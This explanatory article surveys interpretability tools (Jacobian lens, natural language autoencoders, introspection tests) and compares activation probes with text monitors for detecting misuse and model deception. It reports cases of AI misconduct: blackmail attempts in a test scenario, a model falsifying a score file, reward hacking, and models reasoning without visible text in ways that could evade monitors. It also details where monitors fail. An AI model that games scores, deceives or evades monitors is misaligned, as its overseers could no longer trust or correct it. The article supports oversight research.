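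In most runs, then, anyone who could read Sonnet's reasoning could see the recognition. The lens gave an earlier warning, but a reading taken from the prompt can't be used to distinguish between runs of the same version, because all 30 begin with the same text and therefore the same hidden states.

Nanda doubts that the edit shows much about silent recognition. Removing the pattern for "test" also makes a model less likely to write the word, and not writing that it is in a test may change how the model behaves. He still expects some real effect, because Sonnet never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 unedited runs that didn't mention a test. At the edited runs' rate of 13 in 180, there would have been about four attempts. This is suggestive, but the numbers are small, and the researchers didn't report what happened when they removed the patterns for 28 unrelated words. Sonnet also refused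 in 93% of the edited runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test.

### Signs of deception

In a test before its release, Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens listed "manipulation" while the model was typing the false values, and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided on the edit. Gurnee and colleagues think "realistic" likely shows that the model meant the false data to look plausible.

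The record of Opus's actions already showed that it had changed the file, so the readings are evidence only about its intention. They are also ambiguous, since "manipulation" can describe any handling of data. For cases like this one, the paper doesn't report how often the same words appear while a model makes an honest edit, so it is hard to tell how strong the evidence from a single reading is.

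Gurnee and colleagues tested a model with a known flaw. It had been trained first on documents about cheating on coding tests, then with rewards for such cheating, and it went on to misbehave more broadly. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to validate credit card numbers, and counted words like "fraud", "secretly" and "trick" among the top ten readings at the start of its reply. These words were common in the flawed model's readings and almost absent from those of a control model without this training. The signal was strongest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I", and weaker over the first 20 tokens that the model chose itself.

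But the words were already common after the model had learned from the documents, before any training rewarded cheating. They may reflect what the model had recently learned about rather than a plan to deceive the user. Nanda makes a similar point about another of these models, which had learned to exploit biases in the systems that scored its replies, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The lens listed "reward" and "bias" even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" It listed neither word for a control model, nor did the logit lens for the flawed one. Nanda was impressed, because human auditors had found the flaw hard to find, but he warns that this kind of training can make a model represent the topic it was trained on all the time. A flaw that arises in ordinary training might show up less clearly.

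The clearest conflict between the lens and the text came from questions of preference, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. When Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, the researchers began its reply with the other option. The lens then showed "BUT", far more strongly than in the same model before assistant training. In 88% of cases, Sonnet still argued for the option it had been given, with no sign of disagreement in the text. When the researchers began its reply with a factual error, or with a choice that plainly didn't suit the person described, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time. However, the researchers knew Sonnet's preference because they had asked for it earlier, so an overseer could also have learned it by asking.

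### A partial replication

Nanda and two colleagues built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 short texts. Nanda reports that the core claims of the original work replicated, and he thinks that work gives compelling evidence that models store intermediate steps in a form that many later computations can use.

The detailed results are more mixed. Tests with translations and misspelled words replicated, and Nanda also counts a word-association test as a success despite its low scores. Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. On two-step factual questions, swapping the unspoken step worked, but swapping the answer always worked better. The pattern for "France" may therefore change the answer because it resembles the pattern for "Paris", an explanation that the timing test gave evidence against in Claude. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and that the other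 failures may come from a weaker model or from mistakes in the experiment. The replication supports using the lens to read some unspoken content, but it provides little independent support for the spider experiment.

The Qwen work also shows that the readings depend on the model's vocabulary. Some of Qwen's tokens are whole Chinese phrases, and several that mean "what does this mean?" appeared in the readings when a sentence was ambiguous. Subtracting these tokens' patterns made the model less likely to recognise puns, although simply removing the patterns did little. The lens could have missed this idea in a model with an English vocabulary, which has no single token for it.

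Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them, and he expects many false positives. In one case that impressed him, Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the tester returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Opus ignored them and reported made-up progress. While Opus read the results, the lens listed "fake" and "injection", which suggests that Opus took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads. Nanda wouldn't have thought of this explanation from the conversation alone. Researchers can then test it without the lens, for instance by making the results more believable and seeing whether Opus reports them.

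### Descriptions in sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a hidden state in ordinary prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two language models. The first writes a description of a hidden state, and the second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt state is close to the original, so it needs no labels. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the design avoids labels because nobody knows what a hidden state encodes, so there is no correct description to compare with.

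An accurate reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the state, but not that each sentence is true. Because the two models train together, they could develop a private code in which, for example, a mention of rain means that the text is a list. A false detail may also survive because it doesn't make the reconstruction worse. Gurnee and colleagues warn of this risk, and to reduce it they fixed the second model of their oracle lens before training the first. This made the reconstruction much less complete, capturing 31% of the variance on average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions became more informative during training, even though the training rewarded only reconstruction.

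A stronger check is to change the situation and see whether the description changes with it. To check descriptions of a model's awareness of being tested, the NLA study pushed hidden states towards "test" or "ordinary conversation", rewrote test prompts to look like real use, and compared tests with real conversations. Gurnee and colleagues repeated these checks with a simple lens score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation". The score moved in the expected direction on all six sets of tests where they pushed the hidden states. Rewriting the prompts lowered the score on all 11 sets they tried, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

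The two tools also partly agree. Of about 94,000 points where Opus 4.6 was about to reply, the NLA method flagged 198 as showing awareness that the model hadn't expressed. The lens score separated these from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853. The score would still be poor at detecting something so rare, because a cut-off that flagged only 5% of the other points would flag about 4,700 of them, compared with at most 198 that the NLA method also flagged. Nanda expects both tools to rely on the same structure in how models represent words, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

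The best evidence for a description is a fact that someone can verify outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic reports that NLAs helped its researchers find the training data responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested AI agents on investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and found that agents with NLAs did better than the alternatives. Some succeeded even without access to the model's training data.

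The tools also disagreed on the language problem. A user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and Opus replied in Russian. According to the NLA, the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The lens showed nothing Russian at those positions. The lens may have missed a real representation, or the NLA may have described one that wasn't there. Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI investigator one tool or the other and scored its conclusions on six such transcripts. On this one, the investigator scored 6.0 out of 10 with the lens and 9.9 with the NLA, but the correct answers came from the NLA study, which strongly favored the NLA. On four of the six transcripts, the investigator did about as well with the lens, which takes far less compute.

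### Asking the model instead

To test whether models can report what is in their hidden states, researchers add a pattern for some concept to those states and ask the model whether it notices anything. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised this method in 2025 and found that models could at least sometimes detect and describe the addition. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed* gives the success rate as about 20%. Some versions of the models also claimed to notice a concept when none had been added, and the researchers could verify only the most basic parts of the models' reports.

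Gurnee and colleagues got correct reports in most trials, but their task was easier because they began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, and the model only had to name it. When they added no concept, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", which the lens had also listed while the model read the question. So even an answer to a false premise can reflect something in the hidden state. When they added only the part of a concept that the lens patterns can't express, the model rarely named the concept. A model's reports therefore seem to draw on much the same content as the lens, and may miss the same things.

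Asking a model about its internal state can also change that state. Sonnet completed one passage with an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the readings when its task was to predict the next word. When the researchers first asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. A correct answer may therefore show only what a model can work out when asked, and not what was active during the past action someone is investigating.

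Models are less reliable when they explain how they reached an answer. Scientific American describes Claude solving an equation and then giving a textbook explanation that didn't match its internal computation. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* reports that models acting deceptively often seem unaware of it, which Lindsey considers a safety risk. A model unaware of its deception could deny it without lying, so training the model to be more honest wouldn't correct the denial.

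When a model names a concept that was added to its internal state, that is good evidence of privileged information, because the concept appears nowhere in the text. Reports about ordinary behaviour are harder to credit to introspection. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* raises the alternative that a model that says it finds a question confusing may only have inferred that a person would. *Looking Inward* proposes a test for such cases. A model with special access to itself should predict its own behaviour better than a second model can, even after the second model has trained on records of the first model's behaviour.

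## Monitoring by internal state and by text

A monitor has to check every conversation in a running system, whereas a researcher can spend weeks on a few hundred questions. People or other programs also have to deal with each alarm the monitor raises. An activation monitor reads the model's hidden states, usually with a probe. A text monitor reads what the user and the model write, and is usually another language model told what to look for.

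### What each monitor needs

| | Activation monitor | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Access | hidden states, so only someone who runs the model can use it | the text alone |
| Preparation | labelled examples of each thing to detect, and new training for each new model | a written description, with labelled examples as an option |
| Cost per conversation | a small calculation on numbers the model has already computed | another language model reads the whole conversation |
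| Earliest warning of what the model itself will do | before the first word of the reply | once the model has written something that reveals it |
| Main blind spots | anything the labels didn't cover, and unfamiliar kinds of input | anything the model represents but doesn't write |

Probes and text monitors can both check a user's message before the model replies. During the reply, a probe can update its score at every token with almost no extra computation, whereas a text monitor has to process the new text. Timing matters most when the danger comes from the model rather than the user, because the model's written reasoning may reveal a conclusion late or never. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude could be aware of being tested without saying so.

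The difference in computation can be smaller than the table suggests. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a text monitor that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation and reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused. Claude's earlier computations on the conversation are still in memory, so only the instruction and the brief answer require more computation.

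On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger text classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two text monitors, so they exclude harm that both missed. Self-assessment also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. It is less suited to catching deception by the model, because whatever leads a model to mislead the user may also lead it to give a false assessment.

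### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of monitor on the same conversations. The monitors had to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, where a model's output could have serious consequences. They trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B at layer 31 of 80, using examples written by GPT-4o, after removing those whose label could be guessed from particular words. They tested the monitors on six other datasets, including medical notes and requests to use software tools, with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases.

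The text monitors were Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some were only prompted with instructions, while others were fine-tuned on the same examples as the probes. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as the fine-tuned text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest prompted models did better. The probes needed roughly a million times less computation.

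The probe looks weaker at a cut-off that a monitor might use in practice. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best text monitor caught 55%. A prompted Llama 3.1 8B had a lower AUROC than the probe but caught more at this cut-off. AUROC also counts performance at cut-offs that would flag a third of harmless conversations, which few systems could tolerate. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the text monitors are accurate enough to use alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

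Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words. It flagged a message about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Examples from the setting where the monitor will run can help. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the test datasets' development sets improved the probe significantly, and with more examples it overtook the best prompted text monitor. But the researchers didn't give the text monitors the same examples, so we can't tell which kind of monitor benefits more. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned to match GPT-4o's labels rather than to detect high stakes, although human judgments mostly agreed with GPT-4o's.

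McKenzie and colleagues then ran a probe and a text monitor in sequence. The probe scored every conversation, and the text monitor read only those with scores near the middle, where the probe was least certain. The final score for those conversations was the average of the two monitors' scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the text monitor, sending it 40% of the conversations worked as well as sending it all of them. Even a text monitor weaker than the probe improved the result, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. Adding the probe to the strongest text monitor, Llama 3.3 70B, saved computation but didn't improve on that monitor's best score.

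Sending conversations with middling probe scores to a second monitor suits a test in which half the conversations are high-stakes. If only one in 1,000 is high-stakes, nearly all the conversations with middling scores will be low-stakes, and the second monitor will check those instead of the ones with the highest scores.

The experiment also can't show whether hidden states reveal anything that the text doesn't, because the stakes of a conversation are visible in what the user writes. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from a model's internals, so they argue for probes on the grounds that probes need less computation than monitors that read the text.

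### Requests for help with cyberattacks

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on the harder problem of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests closely resemble legitimate ones, such as asking how a past attack worked or whether a program has security holes. The text monitors were Gemini models with a fixed prompt.

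The researchers trained most of the probes only on short inputs but tested them on longer ones too. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly software code. The table shows error rates in percent. Its last row is a weighted average over these and other tests, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading text | Selected probe | Attention probe | Averaging linear probe |
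|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 14.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Missed attacks, short | 8.6 | 16.0 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| Missed attacks, long | 6.1 | 13.4 | 3.0 | 87.9 | 99.1 |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 13.5 | 20.9 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 63.3 |
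| Weighted error | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 6.2 |

The linear probe was reasonably good on short attacks but almost useless on long ones, because it averages its score over the whole input and a 50-token request makes up less than 0.01% of a 900,000-token input. The selected probe calculates a weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest average. This fixed the problem without any long training examples. Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs also worked, with a weighted error of 2.4, but took 22 times as much compute.

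Using the highest score can cause false alarms on long inputs, because more text means more chances for a harmless passage to score high by accident. One variant that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens detected every long attack but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

Neither kind of monitor was better on every type of attack. The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short attacks. The probe missed half as many long attacks, but nearly twice as many that developed over several turns. Text monitors also had trouble with unfamiliar input, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55% of the long attacks. Every monitor missed some requests that people had deliberately disguised. The probes' main advantage was again their cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower than the text monitors'.

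Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a text monitor, using a rule better suited to rare cases than taking the middle scores. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a first cut-off, flags it if the score is above a second, and leaves only the cases in between to the text monitor. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the text monitor, this made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper also describes a setting that sends 8% of prompts to Flash. If all prompts were equally long, that would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so probably either the two figures come from different settings or the uncertain prompts were shorter.

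The saving is much more certain than the improvement in accuracy, because the error bars were wide and most of them overlapped. The study examined only what users sent, so it doesn't show how well probes detect misconduct by the model or whether they could stop a reply partway through.

### How many alarms are right

When deception is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and that a monitor catches 95% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among 100,000 replies, it will flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. It will also flag 1% of the 99,900 honest ones, or 999. About 9% of its 1,094 alarms will be correct.

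Unlike AUROC, the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common deception is. McKenzie and colleagues' probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so about 98% of its alarms would be correct on their balanced test. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were high-stakes, about 4% of the probe's alarms would be correct, compared with about 5% for the text monitor that caught 55%. Catching 55% of cases instead of 43% would therefore make little difference to the people who review the alarms.

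When attacks are rare, a small difference in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the share of a monitor's alarms that are correct. The selected Gemini probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short attacks, but the probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and Flash on 0.3%. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 12% of the probe's alarms would be correct, compared with about 23% of Flash's. The probe would also raise about 4,000 more false alarms per million prompts.

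Monitoring agents is harder because a monitor may check every action they take. If the monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and errors are independent across steps, an honest run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm. In practice, errors within a run are likely to be related, which would concentrate the false alarms in fewer runs.

### When a second reading helps

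A second monitor can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Each alarm multiplies the odds of deception:

odds after the alarm = odds before it × (share of deceptive replies flagged / share of honest replies flagged)

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the ratio is 95% / 1% = 95. After one alarm, the odds are 95 to 999, the same 9% as before. If a second monitor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the odds become 9,025 to 999, or about 90%. The second monitor checks the 1,094 flagged replies and flags about 90 of the 95 deceptive ones and 10 of the 999 honest ones. It checks only about 1% of the traffic, so it can be slow and expensive to run. But the combined system misses about 10 of the 100 deceptive replies instead of 5.

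This depends almost entirely on the two monitors making independent errors. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 honest replies would remain, and only 15% of the final alarms would be right. Two probes on the same hidden state are likely to share mistakes, and so are two language models that read the same misleading word. A record of what an agent did, such as which files it changed, is a better second source because it doesn't depend on how either monitor interprets language. McKenzie and colleagues got better results by combining probes with text monitors, which suggests that the two differ in some of their errors. But the improvement was in AUROC on balanced data, so we don't know how many of one monitor's false alarms the other would rule out when real cases are rare.

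Requiring two monitors to agree also assumes that both can detect the problem. Suppose a probe correctly detects that a model internally represents its situation as a test, but the model writes nothing about this. A text monitor will find nothing, so the combined system will discard exactly the kind of case that an activation monitor is meant to catch.

The opposite rule, which raises an alarm if either monitor does, would keep these cases. With the error rates above, it would catch nearly all 100 deceptive replies but also flag about 1,990 honest ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct. A better response to an unconfirmed alarm from a probe is to gather new evidence, for instance by asking the model a follow-up question or changing the situation to see whether its behaviour changes.

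### What the laboratories use

Google uses probes to detect cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini, drawing on Kramár and colleagues' results. OpenAI uses probes to monitor its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, which read a model's hidden states, as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring system. The next layers are a reviewer model, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

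Both OpenAI and Anthropic expect text to become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could make written reasoning harder to monitor. One is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to read. The other is controlling what the reasoning contains, which makes the text less trustworthy. Models became better at solving problems without written reasoning as base models improved at predicting text, and with some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text could make models better at controlling their reasoning. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that can reason silently or shape its reasoning won't necessarily do so when it matters. They still conclude that more intelligent models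 will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Released models already show signs of this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore prioritised detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

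Lindsey says that the concern about text makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity. But this greater need doesn't make the monitors more accurate. They are also hard to test on unspoken thoughts, because a researcher needs some other way to establish what the model was thinking. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. Training a model against a monitor, whether it reads text or hidden states, can make that monitor less informative.
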